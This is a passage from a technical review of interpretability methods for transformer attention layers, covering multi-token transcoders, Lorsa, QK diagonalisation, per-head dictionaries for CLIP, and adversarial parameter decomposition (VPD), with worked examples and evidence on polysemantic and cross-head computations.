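The loss adds two penalties to the squared error. One is $\lambda$ times the activations. The other is $\mu$ times the size of the ReLU's input wherever that input is negative, which pulls inactive units back towards the point where they would activate. We can estimate how these penalties balance. If a unit is active on a fraction $\rho$ of tokens, raising its bias slightly increases the activation penalty in proportion to $\lambda\rho$ and reduces the other penalty in proportion to $\mu(1-\rho)$. Leaving the reconstruction error aside, the two effects cancel when

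$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=\frac{\mu}{\lambda}.$$

For units that should be active on one token in 10,000, $\mu$ has to be about 10,000 times smaller than $\lambda$. This is consistent with Jermyn and colleagues' report that the best values of $\mu$ were often many orders of magnitude smaller than $\lambda$.

Many of the 100,000 units trained on an 18-layer model had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction units relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these units often had almost the same loadings. Other units gave positive weight to the current token and negative weight to the previous one. If the source activations are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, such a unit outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. It therefore marks where a property begins, which a single softmax head cannot do.

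Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether it helps to learn jointly what a unit moves and where it moves it. Using only single-head units, they compared jointly learned units with units that took their activations from an SAE and learned only the movement. The SAE-based units were harder to interpret, and except at very low L0 they reconstructed the layer no better, and often much worse. They concluded that the QK and OV sides of attention are probably coupled.

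A unit's exact loadings may still be poorly determined, even though limiting each unit to one head made the transcoders less accurate at a given sparsity. The penalties apply to activations, not to the number of heads a unit uses. If two heads have the same attention pattern wherever the unit is active, loadings of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) on those heads give the same output.

The transcoder copies its attention patterns from the model, so it cannot explain them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same gap in replacement models that combine transcoders for the MLP layers with frozen attention patterns. The gap can hide the most important step. For example, if a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to one of the options, the gap hides how it selected that option.

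### The attention replacement layer

Before the transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the attention patterns as well. They trained an attention layer with many more heads than the original to reproduce the original's outputs. Each unit in this replacement layer is a whole head with its own QK and OV circuits. It can combine what several original heads compute, because only the layer's total output has to match.

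To keep the new heads simple, they settled on a penalty that uses the nuclear norm, written $\|\cdot\|_*$, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values:

$$\text{loss}=\text{squared error}+\lambda\sum_h\Big(\|W^h_{QK}\|_*\,\|W^h_{OV}\|_*\Big)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1 .$$

This penalty should give independent skip-trigrams a head each while keeping an induction head whole. To see why, suppose that all nonzero singular values are one and that $\beta=\tfrac34$. A head that implements four independent skip-trigrams needs four directions in its QK circuit and four in its OV circuit, so its penalty is $(4\times4)^{3/4}=8$. Four heads with one skip-trigram each have a total penalty of only 4. An induction head that can match four tokens and copy four tokens has the same penalty of 8, but splitting it makes the total larger:

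| | One head | Four heads | 16 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four skip-trigrams | 8 | 4 | – |
| Induction with four matches and four outputs | 8 | 11.3 | 16 |

With four induction heads, each head keeps all four matches and copies one output. With 16, each head handles one match and one output, if we ignore how dividing a QK circuit affects the softmax.

The behaviours differ in how many combinations they need. A skip-trigram links one match to one output, so four skip-trigrams use only four of the 16 possible combinations. In induction, any match can occur with any output, since "Harry" might precede "Potter" in one text and "Styles" in another. Separate rank-one heads have a lower penalty when a behaviour uses fewer than eight combinations. That threshold varies with $\beta$, from about five for $\beta=0.6$ to about 12 for $\beta=0.9$. Splitting the skip-trigrams doesn't change the penalty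 when $\beta=\tfrac12$, and splitting induction doesn't change it when $\beta=1$. The penalty gives a definite rule for what counts as one unit, but a researcher has to choose that rule.

Calculating singular values at every training step would take a lot of compute. Researchers can avoid this by penalising the sum of the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, because the smallest possible value of that sum, over all ways to factorise the same QK circuit, is twice the circuit's nuclear norm.

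The trained layers contained heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues mostly blamed the optimisation. They had trouble scaling the layer efficiently to many heads, and they had many loss functions and settings to try but no clear metric for comparing them. They still think the approach could work, though not easily. The equivalence theorem implies that a layer with more distinct, nonzero heads than the original would keep some error even with perfect training.

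### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues made a learned attention layer practical with a more restricted design, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). Each unit has an OV circuit of rank one, and many units share a QK circuit. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation from the team at Fudan University that develops the method, gives the computation. For a unit $r$ in group $g$, it is

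$$\tilde z_r(i)=\sum_j A^g_{ij}\,(v_r\cdot x_j),\qquad \hat y_i=\sum_{r\in S_i}\tilde z_r(i)\,u_r .$$

Here $A^g$ is the group's learned softmax pattern, and $S_i$ contains the $K$ units with the largest activations at position $i$. Training minimises the squared error between $\hat y_i$ and the original layer's output. An L1 penalty is unnecessary because $K$ fixes the number of active units.

Lorsa selects active units after moving information, whereas a multi-token transcoder applies its ReLU before moving it. Lorsa units also have no head loading vector. A Lorsa unit can learn a single pattern that replaces several original heads, but researchers must then work out which heads it replaced.

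Without top-$K$ selection, a group of 64 units would be an ordinary head of dimension 64, with the usual freedom to change its internal basis. Selection removes most of this freedom, because changing the basis would usually change which units are among the $K$ largest. The individual directions in a Lorsa group are therefore meaningful in a way that the value coordinates of an ordinary head are not, but this assumes that a sparse description is the right one.

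For Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, He and colleagues trained about 6,000 units per layer and kept 64 active at each position. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads per layer, they used about 32,000 units and kept 128 active. By default, each group has as many units as its queries and keys have dimensions, which gives almost 100 QK circuits per layer for Pythia and about 250 for Llama.

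He and colleagues would have preferred small, independent QK circuits. In Pythia, however, the error rose sharply when the dimension of the queries and keys fell below that of the original heads, or when there were fewer QK circuits than original heads. They also compared ways to obtain the QK circuits:

| QK circuits in Pythia-160M | Variance that Lorsa left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Learned from random starting weights | 11.3% |
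| Learned from a copy of the original weights | 11.2% |
| Fixed at the original weights | 12.4% |

When the QK circuits are fixed copies, every unit uses the pattern of one original head. Learning new patterns instead improved the reconstruction only slightly. OpenMOSS now strongly recommends starting from the original weights. This could affect conclusions about heads, since a unit that resembles one head after training may have started as part of that head.

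To score interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a unit based on eight texts that activated it strongly, then use only that description to predict the unit's behaviour on four other strongly activating texts and four random ones. In 24 comparisons with SAEs on Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six, lower in three, and about the same in 15. Its reconstruction error was somewhat larger than that of an SAE of the same size. This is expected because an SAE receives the vector it reconstructs, while Lorsa has to compute it from the layer's input.

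Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B shows how the units divide up information. On the prompt "36+62=", six units in layers 15 and 16 bring information about the two numbers to the final position:

| Number | Conditions under which the three units are active |
|---|---|
| 36 | from 27 to 43; last digit 4, 5 or 6; last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | from 38 to 63; from 55 to 99; last digit 2 |

Only 36 meets all three conditions for the first number, and only 62 meets those for the second. But a unit's rule can change with the operation. The unit for a last digit of 2 in addition responds to 2 and 12 as the second number in multiplication, and only to 2 in division.

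The paper's ICLR 2026 version still reports that Lorsa and SAEs are about equally interpretable. It adds a new type of unit, subtoken induction heads, which match parts of tokens. If "Marion" appeared earlier as a single token and the current token is "M", such a unit predicts "arion". Ordinary induction would miss this because "M" and "Marion" are different tokens.

Lorsa still leaves out much of the computation. A group's QK circuit can have as many dimensions as an original head's, so the decomposition does not simplify how the layer computes where to attend. Units in the same group share an attention pattern and may not be independent. The original study found that most units were inactive, although *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports that its initialisation method also reduces the share of dead units in replacement layers. Lorsa's errors were correlated with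 those of SAEs on the same layers, which might mean both methods miss the same structure.

Researchers can now use Lorsa units to trace computations through a whole model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa units with transcoders for the MLP layers. The published dictionary has 16,000 units per layer, of which 64 are active at a time. For each unit, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention. These pairs help explain a particular attention score, but their features come from other dictionaries, not from a decomposition of the QK circuit.

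### Decomposing attention scores

Jermyn and colleagues tried to decompose the QK circuits directly, with a method they call QK diagonalisation. Separate encoders turn each query and key into sparse features. The $r$-th query feature $f_r$ interacts only with the $r$-th key feature $g_r$, so the score is approximately

$$s^h_{ij}\approx\sum_r m_r(h)\,f_r(i)\,g_r(j).$$

The weight $m_r(h)$, which is absent in the single-head version, lets a pair contribute to several heads. Training applies a softmax to these scores and compares the result with the original attention pattern. L1 penalties on the query features, the key features and their products keep most pairs inactive, and a further penalty on negative encoder inputs prevents features from going dead.

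The comparison uses attention patterns because many differences between scores barely change the pattern. If three tokens have scores of 10, 2 and 1, the top token receives 99.95% of the attention. Raising the second score to 5 lowers this only to 99.3%. A dictionary that reconstructed queries and keys would use capacity on such differences, which the post *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* calls attention-irrelevant variance. The post also points out that separate dictionaries for queries and keys would not show which query features interact with which key features.

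QK diagonalisation did not reproduce the patterns well with few active pairs. A head's own query and key coordinates already form 64 pairs that give every score exactly, so the method helps only if far fewer than 64 pairs are active. With that few, Jermyn and colleagues could not reduce the normalised squared error to about 0.25. About 1,000 induction features made nearly all the useful contribution, however many features they trained. In single-head experiments, most of the other features were dead. In multi-head experiments, the others were active, but half raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out.

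They suspected that pairs of single directions cannot describe attention with a reasonable number of features, and moved to larger units in which each side is a vector of several dimensions. A training problem could also explain the failure. But larger units seem reasonable, because Lorsa loses accuracy with smaller QK circuits, and Lee and colleagues found that single properties had subspaces of several dimensions.

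Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoided the need for a new QK dictionary. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and expanded each score into contributions from pairs of features. If feature $a$ has activation $\alpha_a$ at the current token and feature $b$ has activation $\gamma_b$ at the attended token, with directions $d_a$ and $d_b$, the pair contributes

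$$\frac{\alpha_a\,\gamma_b\;d_a^\top W^h_{QK}\,d_b}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

The score is the sum of these contributions and the terms for biases and SAE errors. Here, any query feature can interact with any key feature.

In one example, the prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended with "Aunt Mary", which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Sue". The feature for "Mary" interacted with the feature for "token after Mary", and the features for names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. Features from different pairs interacted weakly, so the matrix of contributions had rank at least two. The heads seemed to match the specific name and the general category separately.

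Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to one feature's effect on another in the next layer. Several heads could contribute to the same effect. These contributions are specific to a prompt, unlike the loading vector of a multi-token transcoder, which belongs to a learned unit. The team had considered using multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs for these graphs, but both accumulated too much error across layers.

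The expansion explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns. A token may receive attention because competing tokens have low scores, and researchers still have to look for those tokens by hand.

### Encoding each head separately

One design deliberately prevents units from reading several heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, studied CLIP, a model that compares images with text. CLIP may classify a picture of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" appears on it. They gave each head its own encoder and used a joint decoder to predict the layer's output:

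$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big([W_1z^1,\dots,W_Hz^H]+b\big),\qquad \hat y=Df+b' .$$

The ReLU stands for their sparse activation function, and the loss is the squared error plus an optional L1 penalty. A unit can read from only one head but can write in any direction.

Liu and colleagues argue that an encoder that combines heads makes the units more polysemantic. As background, they note that head outputs in roughly the last fifth of CLIP's layers are almost uncorrelated. Their main evidence is an experiment comparing their design with a combined dictionary of the same capacity. They also used the units to find heads that respond to written words, and shifted those heads' attention away from the image patches. This improved accuracy on misleading images by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%.

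The result shows that heads are useful units for controlling this behaviour. But accurate reconstruction would not show that each computation belongs to one head. The layer's output is a sum over heads, so a dictionary with a separate encoder for each head can reproduce it even when several heads share a computation. For example, if two heads each contribute half of a feature, the dictionary can use two units that write in the same direction.

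Like attention-output SAEs, this design takes the heads' results as given and does not explain how their attention patterns form.

### How rank-one units split a behaviour

Each unit in a multi-token transcoder or Lorsa moves one number along one direction, but an induction head copies many kinds of information. These methods therefore have to divide the head's behaviour among many units, and sparsity can lead them to use more units than the OV circuit has dimensions.

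Suppose a head copies one of three tokens, whose directions lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. The copying map has rank two. We could use one unit for each token, reading and writing along that token's direction. For the first token, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU leaves only the first unit active. Four units along the positive and negative coordinate axes could also copy every token, but most tokens would need two active units:

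| Units | Active units per token | Sum of activations per token |
|---|---|---|
| One per token | 1 | 1 |
| Two positive and two negative axes | 1.67 | 1.24 |

A sparsity penalty favors one unit per token. For example, if ten tokens were spaced evenly around a circle, we could use ten units with suitable thresholds so that only one was active at a time, although the map would still have rank two. Kissane and colleagues found this kind of division in trained SAEs, where hundreds of induction units each predicted a particular next token.

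Thousands of interpretable units in a layer with 12 heads are therefore not evidence of attention superposition in the strict sense. A single head performing one general copying operation could produce all ten units in the circle example. We need to know which units belong together before we can decide whether there are more attentional features than heads.

Jermyn and colleagues clustered their transcoder units by head loading vector, since units with the same loadings use the same attention pattern and can differ only in what they move. They expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no separate groups. SAEs trained on the values of two layers gave a similar result. Jermyn and colleagues inferred that attentional features vary continuously in how many dimensions they move. However, a cluster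 can contain more units than the number of dimensions it moves. In the circle example, ten units represent a two-dimensional map. The power law might therefore partly reflect how many different things a behaviour copies.

Units that move several dimensions could keep such behaviours whole. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a related proposal, a sparse mixture of linear transforms. Each unit applies a low-rank map to the residual stream and is active on few inputs. For attention, Jermyn and colleagues suggest training multi-token transcoders whose units move different numbers of dimensions. Without the nonlinear step, such a unit would be a block term, with a low-rank matrix for what it moves and a head loading vector for how it combines the patterns. Training would also have to determine each unit's rank. The nuclear norm penalty could do this, but the number of combinations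 a behaviour needs before it counts as one unit would again depend on $\beta$.

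## Splitting the weights into parts that span heads

A learned replacement layer imitates an attention layer's outputs using different weights and often a different design, so it may compute them differently. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original weights into a sum of simple parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this for a whole small language model, using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method developed at the company Goodfire. The resulting parts can span several heads.

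### How the method chooses its parts

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of outer products, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta .$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for computations in superposition. Since many such sums exist, VPD looks for one that meets four requirements:

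- The subcomponents add up to the original weights, so $\Delta$ is close to zero.
- Few subcomponents matter on any given input.
- Removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the model's output unchanged.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

A second neural network reads the model's activations and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

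$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1 .$$

If $g_c=1$, the subcomponent always stays in full. If $g_c=0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Training draws some of the $r_c$ at random and chooses others adversarially, using gradient ascent to make the masked model's predictions differ as much as possible from the original's. The loss penalises both this difference and the causal importances.

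The requirement about combinations rules out some misleading decompositions. In the earlier example of a head that copies three tokens with directions 120 degrees apart, a sparse dictionary favored one unit per token. If VPD used one subcomponent per token, each copying its own token at full strength, the first subcomponent alone would give the right answer on the first token. But switching the other two back on would make the output 1.5 times as large as it should be, so the adversary would expose the error. This may be why VPD didn't split its parts further when given more capacity. It always used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents with between half and four times the main run's capacity, while the number of active transcoder units grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

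The importance penalty also counts against the spurious cross-head unit from the OV circuit example, in which two heads each copied one coordinate. On the token $(0,1)$, the original decomposition needs one term, while the alternative with the cross-head unit needs all three of its terms because they cancel one another only when all are present.

A small set of subcomponents can seem to fully explain a prediction when it is tested without an adversary. On "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents raised this to 0.895 with everything else removed, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary partly restored other subcomponents. A set of 150 subcomponents held it at 0.443. The six were enough to promote "her" but did not suppress the model's other predictions.

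An unlimited adversary would make the test too strict. Suppose 100 unused subcomponents each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some output. Together they nearly cancel, but removing only the negative ones leaves about 0.5. For evaluation, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch, so it has to find systematic faults.

A further penalty discourages subcomponents that do several jobs. For a subcomponent that matters at $s$ positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. This quantity is 9,967 for one subcomponent that matters at 1,000 positions, but totals 8,969 for two that matter at 500 positions each. Splitting a subcomponent therefore reduces the penalty if its two halves matter at different positions.

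VPD has two predecessors. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used parts that were each as large as the whole network, which made it computationally demanding. Apollo Research reports that the method largely recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced rank-one subcomponents and random masks. VPD added the adversary and the penalty on frequent use.

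### Attention scores as sums over pairs

An attention layer usually stores the query matrices of all its heads as one large matrix, and does the same for keys. The vector $u_c$ of a query subcomponent therefore contains one slice per head, $u_c^h$. If key subcomponent $e$ reads along $w_e$ and has slices $k_e^h$, and we ignore the remainders, head $h$ computes

$$W_Q^h x_i=\sum_c u_c^h\,(v_c\cdot x_i),\qquad W_K^h x_j=\sum_e k_e^h\,(w_e\cdot x_j).$$

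Multiplying out, with the rotation $R_{i-j}$ from rotary position encoding, gives the attention score:

$$s^h_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{c,e}(v_c\cdot x_i)\,\Big[(u_c^h)^\top R_{i-j}\,k_e^h\Big]\,(w_e\cdot x_j).$$

The factors outside the brackets depend on the tokens and are the same for all heads. The bracket depends on the head and the distance between the tokens, but not on the text. One pair of subcomponents can therefore make different heads attend at different distances. Suppose the rotation turns a plane by 30 degrees per token. The query slice is the same in two heads, but the key slice lines up with it after one token in head 1 and after four in head 2:

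| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket in head 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | −1 |
| Bracket in head 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A head of dimension 128 combines 64 such planes, each rotating at a different speed, so it can attend more to recent tokens without the pattern repeating every 12 tokens.

For a fixed distance, this is a Tucker decomposition of the stacked QK circuits. The bracketed terms form the core tensor, indexed by query subcomponent, key subcomponent and head. The earlier result that minimal CP decompositions contain only single-head terms therefore doesn't apply to these subcomponents. But a Tucker decomposition doesn't uniquely determine its vectors, so the choice of $v_c$ and $w_e$ depends on the masks and penalties.

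To compare pairs, the researchers scale the bracket by the lengths of the reading vectors and adjust its sign to match the subcomponents' usual activations. They also standardise it within each head, because every head has its own softmax.

### Three behaviours in one layer

The model has 67 million parameters, and VPD decomposed the 28 million outside the embeddings. It has four layers, each with six heads of dimension 128, and a residual stream of dimension 768. VPD found 9,972 subcomponents in use, about 205 of them at a given position. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all subcomponents but no remainders, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents whose causal importance was above zero, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

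The case studies concern layer 1, the second layer, where VPD used 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents. Three behaviours appear in its pairs of query and key subcomponents:

| Behaviour | Query subcomponent | Key subcomponent | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to recent tokens | 316, important on 96.7% of tokens | 329, important on 99.8% | strongest in head 1, present in most others |
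| Attending to earlier syntax boundaries | 316 | 119, important on 16% | almost all, at different distances |
| Linking verbs such as "is" to "it" or "there" | 308 | 218 for "it"; 485 for "there", "here" and "it" | mainly head 3, weakly head 5 |

**Recent tokens.** Head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. In head 1 and several others, the bracket for query 316 and key 329 is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing query 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on average attention. On example prompts, subtracting only the contribution of query 316 and key 329 from the scores destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly.

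They then asked whether these heads move the same information. For each head, they measured which directions its OV circuit reads from and writes to, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary. The heads' reading directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and their writing directions about as much or slightly more. This weakly suggests that the heads move different information, perhaps because together they can read more of the residual stream than one head could. The differences from random matrices were small, though, and heads 1 and 2 had more similar OV circuits than random heads would.

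**Syntax boundaries.** Key 119 responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and common words such as "the" and "and". Its interaction with query 316 tends to be strongest at longer distances. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 attend to ones a few tokens back, and head 2 attends weakly to very recent ones. Head 1 mostly increases a boundary token's attention to itself. The heads again read different directions, though they write to somewhat more similar ones than random heads would. Information about the last boundary could help the model close brackets or continue lists, but the researchers didn't trace how later layers use it.

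**"It" and "there".** Linguists call "there" existential when it asserts that something exists, as in "there is a problem", and call "it" expletive when it refers to nothing, as in "it is unusual". Query 308 responds to many linking verbs, but it usually matters only when the verb follows a word like "it", "there" or "here", and not in "she is". Key 218 responds to any "it", including one that refers to something, as in "it is mine". Key 485 responds most to "there". Both keys detect expletive "it", but in the phrase "make it probable" only key 218 causes attention to "it". The detection is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Both keys tend to be active with the same four value subcomponents, and key 485 with one more.

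### One computation, or several that share a direction

The first sign that these behaviours span heads was that most query and key subcomponents have weight in every head. This is weak evidence, because VPD decomposes one matrix that contains all the heads, so subcomponents span them by default. A random vector of 768 numbers would have about a sixth of its squared length in each of six heads, give or take two percentage points. The norms also depend on arbitrary scaling, since doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix doubles the length of every query slice in that head without changing the model. A subcomponent concentrated in a few heads, such as query 308, is therefore more informative than one spread over all of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that confirming a distributed computation requires understanding it, not just measuring norms.

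VPD's penalties can also merge unrelated uses of one direction. Suppose head 1 reads $v$ to look for punctuation and head 2 reads $v$ to look for names. Together, their query matrices contain

$$\begin{pmatrix}u^1\\u^2\end{pmatrix}v^\top=\begin{pmatrix}u^1\\0\end{pmatrix}v^\top+\begin{pmatrix}0\\u^2\end{pmatrix}v^\top .$$

We can describe them with one subcomponent or two. In the published run, a subcomponent that mattered at $s$ positions cost $s+\tfrac12s\log_2(1+s)$, up to an overall factor:

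| When the two heads' queries matter | One subcomponent | Two subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| At the same 1,000 positions | 5,984 | 11,967 |
| At 500 positions each, with no overlap | 5,984 | 5,484 |

If the heads use $v$ on the same tokens, a single query subcomponent incurs a much lower penalty than separate ones, even though the heads attend to different things. The key subcomponents may still separate what the two heads attend to. A query subcomponent that spans heads could therefore just mean that those heads read a common direction on the same tokens.

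This matters most for query 316. To attend by distance alone, a head needs a query that is roughly the same for every token. If several heads had each learned this preference separately, they would probably all read whatever is common to most tokens, and VPD would combine their queries. The first ablation shows that several heads depend on this shared direction, but it doesn't isolate attention to recent tokens, because query 316 also takes part in attention to syntax boundaries. The second test isolates the pair and is the best evidence that one part of the weights controls a behaviour in several heads. Both tests measured attention patterns, so they don't show whether later layers use the heads' outputs together. If the heads move different information, they could be performing one large computation or several that share a rule for where to attend.

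The evidence for the syntax boundary behaviour comes from weights and example prompts, with no comparable ablation. The distances differ between heads, which could mean that the heads split one behaviour between them or that they perform separate behaviours with a common key. The "it" and "there" detector has the clearest function of the three, but it is mostly in one head.

None of this is evidence of attention superposition in the strict sense, and the researchers don't claim it is. There are fifteen query subcomponents in six heads, but a single head with 128 dimensions has room for many query directions without interference.

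### Uniqueness and agreement between runs

VPD can choose between decompositions that the weights alone leave open, because it takes into account which inputs occur. The matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, used earlier to show that matrix factorisations aren't unique, had these two decompositions:

$$(1,0)\circ(2,0)+(0,1)\circ(0,1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1,0)\circ(2,-1)+(1,1)\circ(0,1).$$

The number of terms each needs depends on the input:

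| Inputs | Terms needed by the left sum | Terms needed by the right sum |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$ | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Many different mixtures of both coordinates | usually 2 | usually 2 |

For example, the input $(1,2)$ is perpendicular to $(2,-1)$, so the right sum's first term contributes nothing and we can remove it. The first row favours the left sum and the second the right, although the matrix is the same. In the last row, both terms are almost always in use, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either sum. When two subcomponents always matter together, only their sum is well determined.

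This is a concern for behaviours that are active on most tokens. A reader of the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* similarly argued that the method seems to rely on each part mattering on only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding may be active on many.

VPD can also leave out redundant mechanisms. If two mechanisms can each produce the right output, VPD can mark one as important and treat the other as removable. This meets its requirements because any combination that includes the marked mechanism works, but the explanation leaves out the other mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, built a toy model that learned the same copying task in two attention layers. The decomposition of this model missed many of the attention subcomponents.

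No one has proved that VPD's solution is unique. To measure how well separate runs agree, the VPD researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, matched each vector to the most similar one in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.48 for writing vectors and 0.52 for reading vectors, compared with about 0.13 for untrained ones. For whole subcomponents $u_cv_c^\top$ it was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.44 when trained, like VPD, on the model's final output, and 0.81 when trained to reproduce each layer's output. The researchers are unsure how important these numbers are, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

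Vigouroux and Sharkey got more consistent results by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen texts and leaving everything else in the remainder. They applied their method twice to the same four-layer model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The reading vectors agreed closely between runs, but the writing vectors of the query and key matrices agreed less well. One reason may be that queries and keys can rotate together without changing the attention scores. The adversary should prevent this, because a rotated key would no longer fit the original query, but apparently it does so only partly.

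These less consistent vectors specify how a query or key subcomponent is spread over the heads. A rotation inside each head would not change the length of that head's slice of the vector, so the division between heads might still be stable across seeds. Neither study reports checking this.

The choice of texts also affects the parts. The two prompts together gave 77 subcomponents, but the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that subcomponents that are always active together on the target texts can merge into one.

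### Robustness and larger models

The published decomposition withstands only a limited search by the adversary. After 20 steps of optimisation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Perfect robustness may not be desirable, for the reason given above, but the researchers suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

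They also consider the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey moved closer to such models by decomposing a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. Using the same two prompts, they found 248 subcomponents. They picked two specific to "np" and two specific to "pd", in the value matrix and the MLP of one layer, and swapped their writing directions. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The edit shows that these subcomponents control the completions, but it doesn't test whether they combine computations from several heads.

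Evidence from models with billions of parameters is less encouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models. A language model judge saw four texts that activated a subcomponent and one that activated a different subcomponent, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time:

| Matrix | VPD | Method of Cao and colleagues |
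|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 22% | 57% |

Their own method ties each subcomponent to a learned activation feature and trains it to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. Adding this local training signal to VPD raised its Qwen score only slightly, to 24%. Ignoring low causal importances had greatly improved VPD's scores on the four-layer model, but its scores on the two larger models stayed near chance. These results come from the developers of a competing method, who tested single matrices instead of whole models.

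Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and used the subcomponents to study indirect object identification. They looked inside heads that earlier work had linked to the task. In head 8.6, removing one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from the weights suppressed most of the attention pattern that the head uses for the task. They did not measure how each subcomponent's weight is distributed across heads.

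## Does the evidence call for units other than heads?

The idea that heads are the wrong units combines three claims. A single head may be polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated things, which would call for units smaller than a head. A single computation may be distributed over several heads, which would call for units that cross them. And a layer may hold more computations than it has heads, with interference between them, which is the strict sense of attention superposition. The evidence from language models is good for the first two claims but much weaker for the third.

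### Single heads with several jobs

Kissane and colleagues used their attention-output SAEs to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they took the ten features that drew most heavily on it and judged by eye whether those features were related. They found closely related features in only 14 heads, and therefore estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

The features of one of these heads, 10.2, suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. Kissane et al. checked this without relying on SAEs by building a dataset for each task and deleting the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Deleting head 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss on both tasks. He et al. point to successor heads as another example, since they turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but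 also copy tokens and help with acronyms.

The clearest case is a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work identified it as a line-width head, which attends from one newline to the previous one and helps compute the length of the line between them. Luger and colleagues looked at the head on ordinary text and found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the head attends from the second to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776". It also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours account for most of the examples they saw.

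The head's representations of different tokens might still be similar, so Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They projected each set onto the directions in which it varied most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections. They use such plots to generate hypotheses, because a direction with high variance need not affect attention. The plots also did not reveal a gap in their description of the head. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

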